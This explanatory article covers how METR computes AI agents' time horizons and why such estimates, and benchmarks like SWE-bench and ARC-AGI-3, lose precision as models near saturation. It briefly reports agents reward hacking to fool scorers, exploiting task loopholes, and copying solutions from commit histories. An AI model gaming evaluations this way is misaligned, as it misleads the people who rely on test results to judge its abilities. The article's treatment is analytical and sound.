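# Why task-length measurements of AI agents become unreliable as models improve

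## What is a task-length metric and how is it computed?

A task-length metric rates an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The best-known such metric is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour, METR's statistical model predicts that it will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human an hour.

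The figure has grown very fast. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which put the figure at two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

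### Why METR measures in human time

Most measurements of AI progress come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. In an agent benchmark, the model has to act as well as answer. It opens files, writes and runs code, reads error messages and tries again, until it submits something that a scoring program can check.

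New benchmarks tend to be hard at first, but models eventually score near the maximum. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the time-horizon paper, described the problem this creates on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so comparing the models of 2017 with those of 2025 means comparing an easy benchmark with a hard one, more or less by intuition. Kwa and colleagues add that benchmark creators often choose questions because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people.

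Human time puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale, in a familiar unit. The statistics come from item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the record of who got what right. METR estimates agents' ability from their results, but uses the logarithm of human time as each task's difficulty instead of estimating that from the results too. One practical benefit is that an agent's horizon does not depend on which other agents METR tested. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this anchoring to an outside scale the key idea of the plot and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as a precedent.

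The metric depends on human time being a decent guide to what AI agents find hard, and on average it is. When Kwa and colleagues regressed their models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, the line accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks. Individual tasks can still fall far from that line. In one experiment, the METR team took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of research papers and made it messier, with meaningless file names and a vaguer prompt. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", and o1 would often search for exactly that string, find nothing because the file said "ARA report", and guess. The vaguer prompt led it to search more broadly.

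Filan raised a more basic worry, that timing only people who can do a task misses part of what makes it hard. Multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation take such people about the same few minutes, yet the equation is surely harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to leave that difference out. Plenty of benchmarks already test for knowledge that few humans have, and models do very well on them. Models could solve olympiad mathematics while remaining, in his words, "kind of idiots" at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Length, with expertise held roughly constant, might get closer to measuring how many steps an agent can string together. That seems a good reason to want such a metric, but it doesn't show that human time captures this ability, and Rein called the question open.

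### The tasks

Each task has written instructions, usually some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. The first version of the task suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks from three collections.

Sixty-six of the tasks come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions). Each is a single step in a programmer's work that takes one to thirty seconds. One task is to choose which of four files most likely contains a password, with options including credentials.txt and main.py. METR wrote these tasks to measure the oldest models, because GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer.

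HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take humans from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, it must rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that the program runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor.

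The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench and are open-ended machine learning research problems, each given a fixed rating of eight hours. In one of them, the agent gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model) and must recover as much of the model's original performance as it can.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite, TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the revisions fixed confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The counts below are METR's, except those in the second and fourth rows, which are calculated from the others.

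| | TH1.0 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks under 8 hours | 156 | 197 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Share of 8 hours or more | 8% | 14% |

Both suites are weighted toward short tasks. Nearly 40% of TH1.0 tasks take a person 30 seconds or less, and the seven RE-Bench problems make up half of the 14 long tasks. A critical essay, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that the original suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that the tasks used in the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added another set, TH2, with far longer tasks.

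Changing the task suite changes the estimated time horizon. Between TH1.0 and TH1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. A time horizon is therefore always specific to both the agent and the task suite.

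### Timing the people and running the agents

METR measures a task's human time by paying skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt it while being timed. Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the HCAST tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. For TH1.0, METR used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

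METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If one baseliner needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while an ordinary average would be 75. Some people take several times as long as others, and Rein told AXRP that METR did not want the slowest person to dominate the result. METR excludes failed attempts, which tends to make difficult tasks look shorter than they are. Where it has no usable timing, it uses an expert estimate.

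RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours and uses the average score that people reached in roughly that time as the pass mark.

The agents get the same instructions and tools as the people. A harness, the software around the model, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output until the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget. Because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, METR repeats each task several times (eight in the original paper, six in its later practice). METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. When the scoring program gives a number, the run passes if it meets a threshold, which in HCAST is the target score the baseliners were aiming for. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent fools the scorer without doing the task, and correct the result if they find it.

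### From passes and fails to a time horizon

METR now has, for each agent, a long list of attempts, each with a human time and a verdict. Arranged by human time, the passes crowd towards the short tasks and the fails towards the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%:

**logit p(t) = b (log₂ h − log₂ t)**

Here p(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a human time t, and the logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The fit has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the steepness b with which the chance of success falls as t increases. A computer searches for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most likely. h is the 50% horizon because the right-hand side is zero when t equals h, which makes the odds one to one and the chance of success 50%.

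The formula is easy to use by hand because the base-2 logarithm counts doublings. If an agent has a horizon h of one hour and a slope b of 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the right-hand side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds of success are then e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% chance. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the right-hand side is −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%.

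The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. The logit of 0.8 is about 1.39, and dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below one hour, or roughly 12 minutes. This agent's time horizon is therefore one hour at 50% success but only about 12 minutes at 80%. The slope of 0.6 is illustrative but realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

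Many of METR's tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. The fit therefore gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. The fit also includes regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in this penalty had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had changed those of older models less.

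A bigger assumption in the formula is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data without fixing its shape in advance. Over most of the range, the result was close to METR's straight line, but between two and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, meaning that the agents found half-hour tasks hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. An agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their version also predicted the outcomes of tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did.

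Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling looks like a straight line. In the original paper, the doubling time was about seven months.

### What the number does not mean

People have often misread this plot. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review blamed the complexity of its measures. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, complained in a note for METR (2026) that people overstate the precision of the results and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

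He first corrects the most common mistake, which is to take the time horizon for the length of time an agent can work on its own. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the agent's own time does not enter the calculation. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. Running for eight hours does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, since it may have been working on something a person could do in a few hours.

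The horizon is not the longest task an agent can complete. The agent in the worked example passes nearly a quarter of four-hour tasks and fails nearly a quarter of 15-minute ones, and its success rate does not change suddenly at its one-hour horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, at one point describes the figure as based on the longest task the model can complete, but gives the correct method further down.

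The 50% is an average across tasks of a given length, and the agent's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed around a third of the tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which task is picked, and running the agent again will often not help.

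The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. A one-hour horizon on these tasks does not mean that a model can do everything people do in an hour. Epoch AI points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write them as part of their daily work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work.

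Even within software, "human time" means the time taken by someone who is good at the job but new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Across the problems they could compare, contractors took five to 18 times as long, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The same task may take only minutes for someone who knows the code well.

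By "long task", METR means something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish within the hour.

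## How do agent benchmarks run out of room?

An agent benchmark runs out of room, or becomes saturated, when the best models fail so few of its tasks that their scores no longer show which model is better. Recent benchmarks have approached this point quickly. The best score on the coding test SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

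### Why a score near 100% carries little information

Suppose one model scores 98% on a test of 100 tasks and another scores 99%. With a different 100 tasks of the same kind, both scores might have been slightly different, and the standard error estimates by how much. For a model that passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.4 percentage points for the first model and 1.0 for the second. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.7 points, so a one-point gap could easily be luck. The test would need nearly 1,200 tasks for a one-point gap to be twice its standard error.

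This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models attempted the same tasks. Comparing the models task by task is usually more sensitive, but it doesn't help much here. The models have three failures between them, so they can disagree on at most three tasks.

Standard errors are smaller near the ceiling than elsewhere. A model that scores 50% on the same test has a standard error of five points. But the gaps between models shrink even faster than the standard errors do. Going from 98% to 99% is a large improvement, because it halves the failures and roughly doubles the odds of success, from 49:1 to 99:1. Two weaker models whose odds differed by the same factor might score 50% and 67%. That 17-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it would be easy to notice.

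Even a score of 100 out of 100 is just about compatible with a true success rate of 97%, because a model that would fail 3% of all such tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row.

Other kinds of score have ceilings too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, a model completed all 32 for the first time. The step count can go no higher, so only the share of attempts that complete the attack can still rise.

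### What the failures on SWE-bench were made of

Benchmark scores can stop rising for three reasons. The models may have mastered the tasks, in which case they will do just as well on new tasks of the same kind. The training data may have included the tasks or their solutions, in which case the models will do worse on new ones. Or some tasks may be broken, so that even a correct solution fails and the highest score possible without cheating is below 100%. The score alone doesn't show which reason applies, and each needs a different remedy: harder tasks for the first, unpublished tasks for the second, and repairs for the third.

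SWE-bench Verified had at least two of these problems. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the code from before the project's developers addressed it, and must write the change. Hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI released this set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and filtered out faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks at the time. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, but the last six percentage points had taken six months.

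That month, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that requires details missing from the problem description. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work beyond what the description asks for. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

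The 59.4% applies only to these difficult cases, so it comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model was already within three points of that.

The same 82 problems mattered much less in 2024. A model that scores 33.2% fails 334 problems, so the flawed ones can account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, and up to 82 of those could be flawed. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks but still fail the flawed ones, until most of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. These grading errors, known as label noise, therefore distort metrics most when they require high reliability.

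The first sign of the other trouble was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the flawed problems, which OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter and roughly when the project had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 could see the solutions and had up to 15 turns to try different approaches, and a separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from its ID alone.

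This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI doesn't estimate what they would have scored otherwise. Exposure raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so a figure like 80.9% could overstate or understate a model's skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had built it as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to the new test. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that models were approaching the ceiling of earlier tests.

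OpenAI soon retracted its recommendation of the replacement benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit similar to the earlier one. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated those tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers working separately, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

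Many of the tests were again too strict, but some were too lenient and would pass an incomplete fix. The engineers considered leniency the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%. Excluding these lenient tasks, both reviews found flaws that could make a correct solution fail in roughly a quarter of the benchmark. A model that failed all of those tasks would score at most about 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%.

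Models must therefore be able to pass some tasks despite their flaws, perhaps by guessing the detail that the tests require. Some of the passes may also be undeserved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

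### How one model can both saturate a test and not saturate it

Keeping a test private doesn't fully prevent exposure either. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the official test items of its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 reasoning tests secret. Each item shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. But the secret items resembled the public ones, so a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a reasoning transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The transcript shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had trained on similar puzzles.

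For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation deliberately made the secret tasks different from the public ones. The tasks are small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human takes *h* actions to finish a level and the agent takes *a* actions, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a game's total can't exceed 100%.

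When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% and the worst scored 0.10%. Scores this low distinguish models about as poorly as scores near 100% do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.18% for Opus 4.7, lower than Opus 4.6's score, but this is weak evidence that the newer model was worse.

The jump came in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, each run at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that earlier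 work stays available.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the scores span 45 points and, apart from an odd result at the bottom, rise with more reasoning. In the Provider Adapter, all six scores fall within about three points, and the best comes from the third-highest reasoning setting. The same games can therefore still distinguish Astra's high reasoning settings from its low ones in the Standard harness, but barely can in the Provider Adapter. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is "saturated" depends on the harness as well as the model.

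Comparing scores without accounting for the harness can badly exaggerate progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the older model had run in a different harness, the Standard one. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

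Memory seems to explain much of the difference between the harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells access to these features and benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra were consistent with this finding.

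ARC Prize has a reasonable motive for using a plain harness, because people can build their own understanding of a game into the software, and the score then partly measures that understanding. In early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without any harness and 97.1% with a specially engineered one. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, which adds general-purpose memory but no strategies for playing. The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI deploys its models.

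This problem extends beyond puzzle games. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, lists how to divide credit between model and harness among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. METR also measures time horizons by running a model in a particular harness, so a better harness could lengthen a horizon without any change to the model.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a score can reach its limit before the underlying measurement does. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. An agent that halved the number of actions again could barely raise its score, but ARC Prize would still see the improvement in the action counts.

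### Why human time was expected to last longer

When a test saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, and the old series of scores ends. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay about METR's original paper, describes the resulting scores as separate lines that nobody can join into a long-term trend.

Rankings that combine several tests have the same problem when their makers change the mix of tests. Artificial Analysis overhauled its Intelligence Index in October 2026, adding many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. A drop that sudden comes from the change to the index, but a reader who saw only the scores before and after could easily mistake it for a change in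 the models.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans seemed to keep benchmarks from running out of room, because time has no maximum. When agents master the one-hour tasks, researchers can add ten-hour tasks and continue the same series, even if the estimates shift, as they did between TH1.0 and TH1.1. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead links different benchmarks by estimating their difficulty statistically.

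However, the common scale works only for tasks that are reasonably alike. People can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, but the best models of March 2026 scored below 1% on them. GPT-5, released the previous year, already had a time horizon of more than three hours on METR's tasks.

The scale also works only while agents fail some of the tasks, because METR needs sound tasks both shorter and longer than an agent's 50% horizon. Suppose a suite's longest tasks took one hour. On the curve from the worked example, with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would pass 93% of those tasks, and an agent with a 200-hour horizon would pass 99%. If the suite had 30 of these one-hour tasks, the second agent would pass only about two more than the first, despite having a time horizon ten times as long.

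## What happens to the estimate when a model solves almost every task?

When a model solves almost every task, METR's method still produces a time horizon, but the estimate depends increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve and on a few results. A single task can change the estimate by hours, and the confidence interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR's estimates for the strongest models began to have these problems in early 2026.

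### Why the curve needs failures as well as passes

The tasks an agent passes give a rough lower limit on its horizon, and the tasks it fails give a rough upper limit. If the agent fails almost none of the long tasks, the data provide little evidence of an upper limit. Researchers can still extend the curve past the longest task until it reaches 50%, but this extrapolation assumes that success rates keep falling at the same pace on tasks that nobody has given to the agent.

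A small example shows how quickly the estimate gets out of hand. Suppose a suite has only five tasks, each of which takes a human 16 hours, and an agent attempts each one once. If the slope is fixed at 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, the formula for the curve can be rearranged to give the horizon in hours:

**h = 16 × 2^(logit(p) / 0.6)**

Here p is the share of the five tasks that the agent passes. With two passes, p is 0.4 and its logit is about −0.41. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68, so the horizon is 0.68 doublings below 16 hours, or about 10 hours. The middle column of this table gives the horizon for each number of passes.

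| 16-hour tasks passed | Horizon from these tasks alone | Horizon with twenty 4-hour tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 26 hours | 21 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 79 hours | 28 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No upper limit | 39 hours |

The third pass adds about 16 hours to the estimate, and the fourth adds more than 50. After the fifth, no finite horizon fits best, because a longer horizon always makes five passes out of five more likely.

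Five passes make short horizons implausible, but they are compatible with horizons of both 100 and 10,000 hours. If the five results are independent, an agent with a 20-hour horizon has only about a 5% chance of passing all of them, compared with 39% for a 100-hour horizon and 98% for a 10,000-hour horizon.

METR's real fit is more stable than this because it pools the long tasks with many shorter ones. Suppose the same agent also attempts twenty 4-hour tasks and passes 16. An agent with a 10,000-hour horizon should pass practically all of them, so the four failures are strong evidence against such a long horizon. When the slope is fixed and every task has equal weight, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. In the right-hand column of the table, the estimates now rise from 17 to 39 hours, and even a perfect score on the 16-hour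 tasks yields a finite estimate.

The 39-hour estimate is still an extrapolation, since it is more than twice the length of the longest task in the example. It also depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the same passes and failures give about 57 hours. If the agent had also passed all twenty of the 4-hour tasks, the estimate would again have no upper limit.

METR's fit instead estimates the slope from each agent's results on all the tasks, most of which are far shorter than a strong agent's horizon. An agent's results on ten-minute tasks can therefore change the estimate of how it would do on a 20-hour task.

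### The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Adding long tasks helped for a while. In TH1.0, the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. In TH1.1, which had about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, it was 12 hours, or 2.3 times the estimate. But when METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it already cautioned that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

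Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with an estimate of about 14.5 hours. A correction in March reduced this to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of the interval was again more than five times the estimate. In its progress report for February, METR described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares this with saturation on an ordinary benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, so it is obvious that the test no longer separates them. On METR's chart, a saturated suite instead produces a high point with a very wide interval. A reader who looks only at the point sees Opus 4.6 at twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, and may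 not notice that the measurement has become much less precise.

METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee in an interview that adding or removing one task might have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

METR's method of calculating its intervals helps explain why they stretch upward. METR uses a bootstrap, which imitates testing an agent on a different set of tasks. A computer draws task families at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to the result and repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

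The suite has about 80 families, so any one family is absent from roughly 37% of these random draws. If all of an agent's failures on long tasks came from three families, about 5% of the draws would contain none of those failures, and the horizons fitted to them could be enormous. A 95% interval leaves out only the highest 2.5% of results, so these draws would determine its upper limit. An upper limit of 66 hours may therefore reflect a shortage of difficult tasks more than evidence that Opus 4.6 could do 66-hour tasks.

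In March 2026, METR had a limited period to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next and stronger model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends down to about half of 16 hours, so "at least" does not mark a safe minimum. It means that METR declined to say how far above 16 hours its best estimate lay.

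Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage" and decided not to give precise estimates for models above 16 hours. It posted its general notice about these values in May, when it added Mythos Preview to its results page.

The Decoder reports that METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. However, METR did not think the results were robust enough to compare such models precisely or to extrapolate from.

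The tests may have found a difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, even though the interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. METR calculates each interval separately, and much of the width reflects uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the suite, but both models were tested on the same suite. If one model passed nearly everything the other passed and several more tasks, it would have a clear lead on those tasks despite the overlap.

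### How the choice of curve affects the answer

In March 2026, METR published a research note on how much its results depend on its analysis choices. The note covers one correction METR had made and a range of alternatives it tried but did not adopt. It repeatedly discusses Opus 4.6, because that model had the longest horizon at the time and the data constrained its curve the least.

Until March 3, METR's fit included a regularization penalty equal to the square of the slope, which favored curves that fall gently over steeper ones. METR corrected this by giving the results 10,000 times as much weight relative to the penalty, so the penalty no longer had any practical effect.

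The effect of a gentler curve depends on whether most of the tasks an agent attempted are shorter or longer than its horizon. A strong agent has attempted mostly shorter tasks and passed most of them. A curve that fits those passes but falls gently reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, a curve at 80% for four-hour tasks reaches 50% at about 20 hours with a slope of 0.6, and at about 27 hours with a slope of 0.5. The penalty therefore made the estimated horizons of strong models too long.

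The penalty had the opposite effect on weak agents, making their horizons too short. Most of the evidence about a weak agent comes from failures on tasks longer than its horizon, and a gentle curve has to go further left, toward shorter tasks, before it climbs to 50%. An agent in the middle has plenty of tasks on both sides of its horizon, so a change of slope mostly tilts its curve around the 50% point without moving the horizon.

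This is why the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models most. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 to 12 hours, a drop of 17%, which is close to the maximum of 20%. The 80% horizons, however, changed more for earlier models than for recent ones.

The same mechanism makes METR's fit sensitive to careless mistakes on easy tasks. On a logistic curve, an agent almost never fails tasks far below its horizon, but real agents occasionally do. Fitting penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. A failure adds about 3 points to the penalty if the curve predicted a 95% chance of success, but 6.9 points if it predicted 99.9%. A shallower curve reduces this penalty by lowering the predicted chance of success on easy tasks, but it also extends the agent's 50% horizon.

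To see how much this matters, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, so that even on the easiest task the chance of failure is at least 0.5%. Others replace the logistic curve with shapes that allow more failures on short tasks, or drop the fixed shape and follow the average success rate. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the alternatives reduced the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%.

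To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the agent's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, a shared slope also beat METR's separate slopes, on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope is attractive near the ceiling because it also draws on the results of weaker models, which fail many of the long tasks. Based on METR's figures, a shared slope would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about eight hours and 20 minutes.

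This is a reason to prefer the lower figure, but not a decisive one. A shared slope assumes that strong models' success rates decline with task length just as weaker models' do. More importantly, this check can only compare predictions for tasks that exist, and none of METR's tasks took more than 30 hours, so a curve could predict results on all of them well and still be badly wrong about 100-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect the roughly straight-line relationship found so far between human time and difficulty to hold for longer tasks. It might flatten again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, or steepen.

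Some choices have little effect on the estimate. METR tried removing the weighting that reduces the influence of large task families and, separately, dropping the very short SWAA tasks. Neither changed the horizons by more than 10%.

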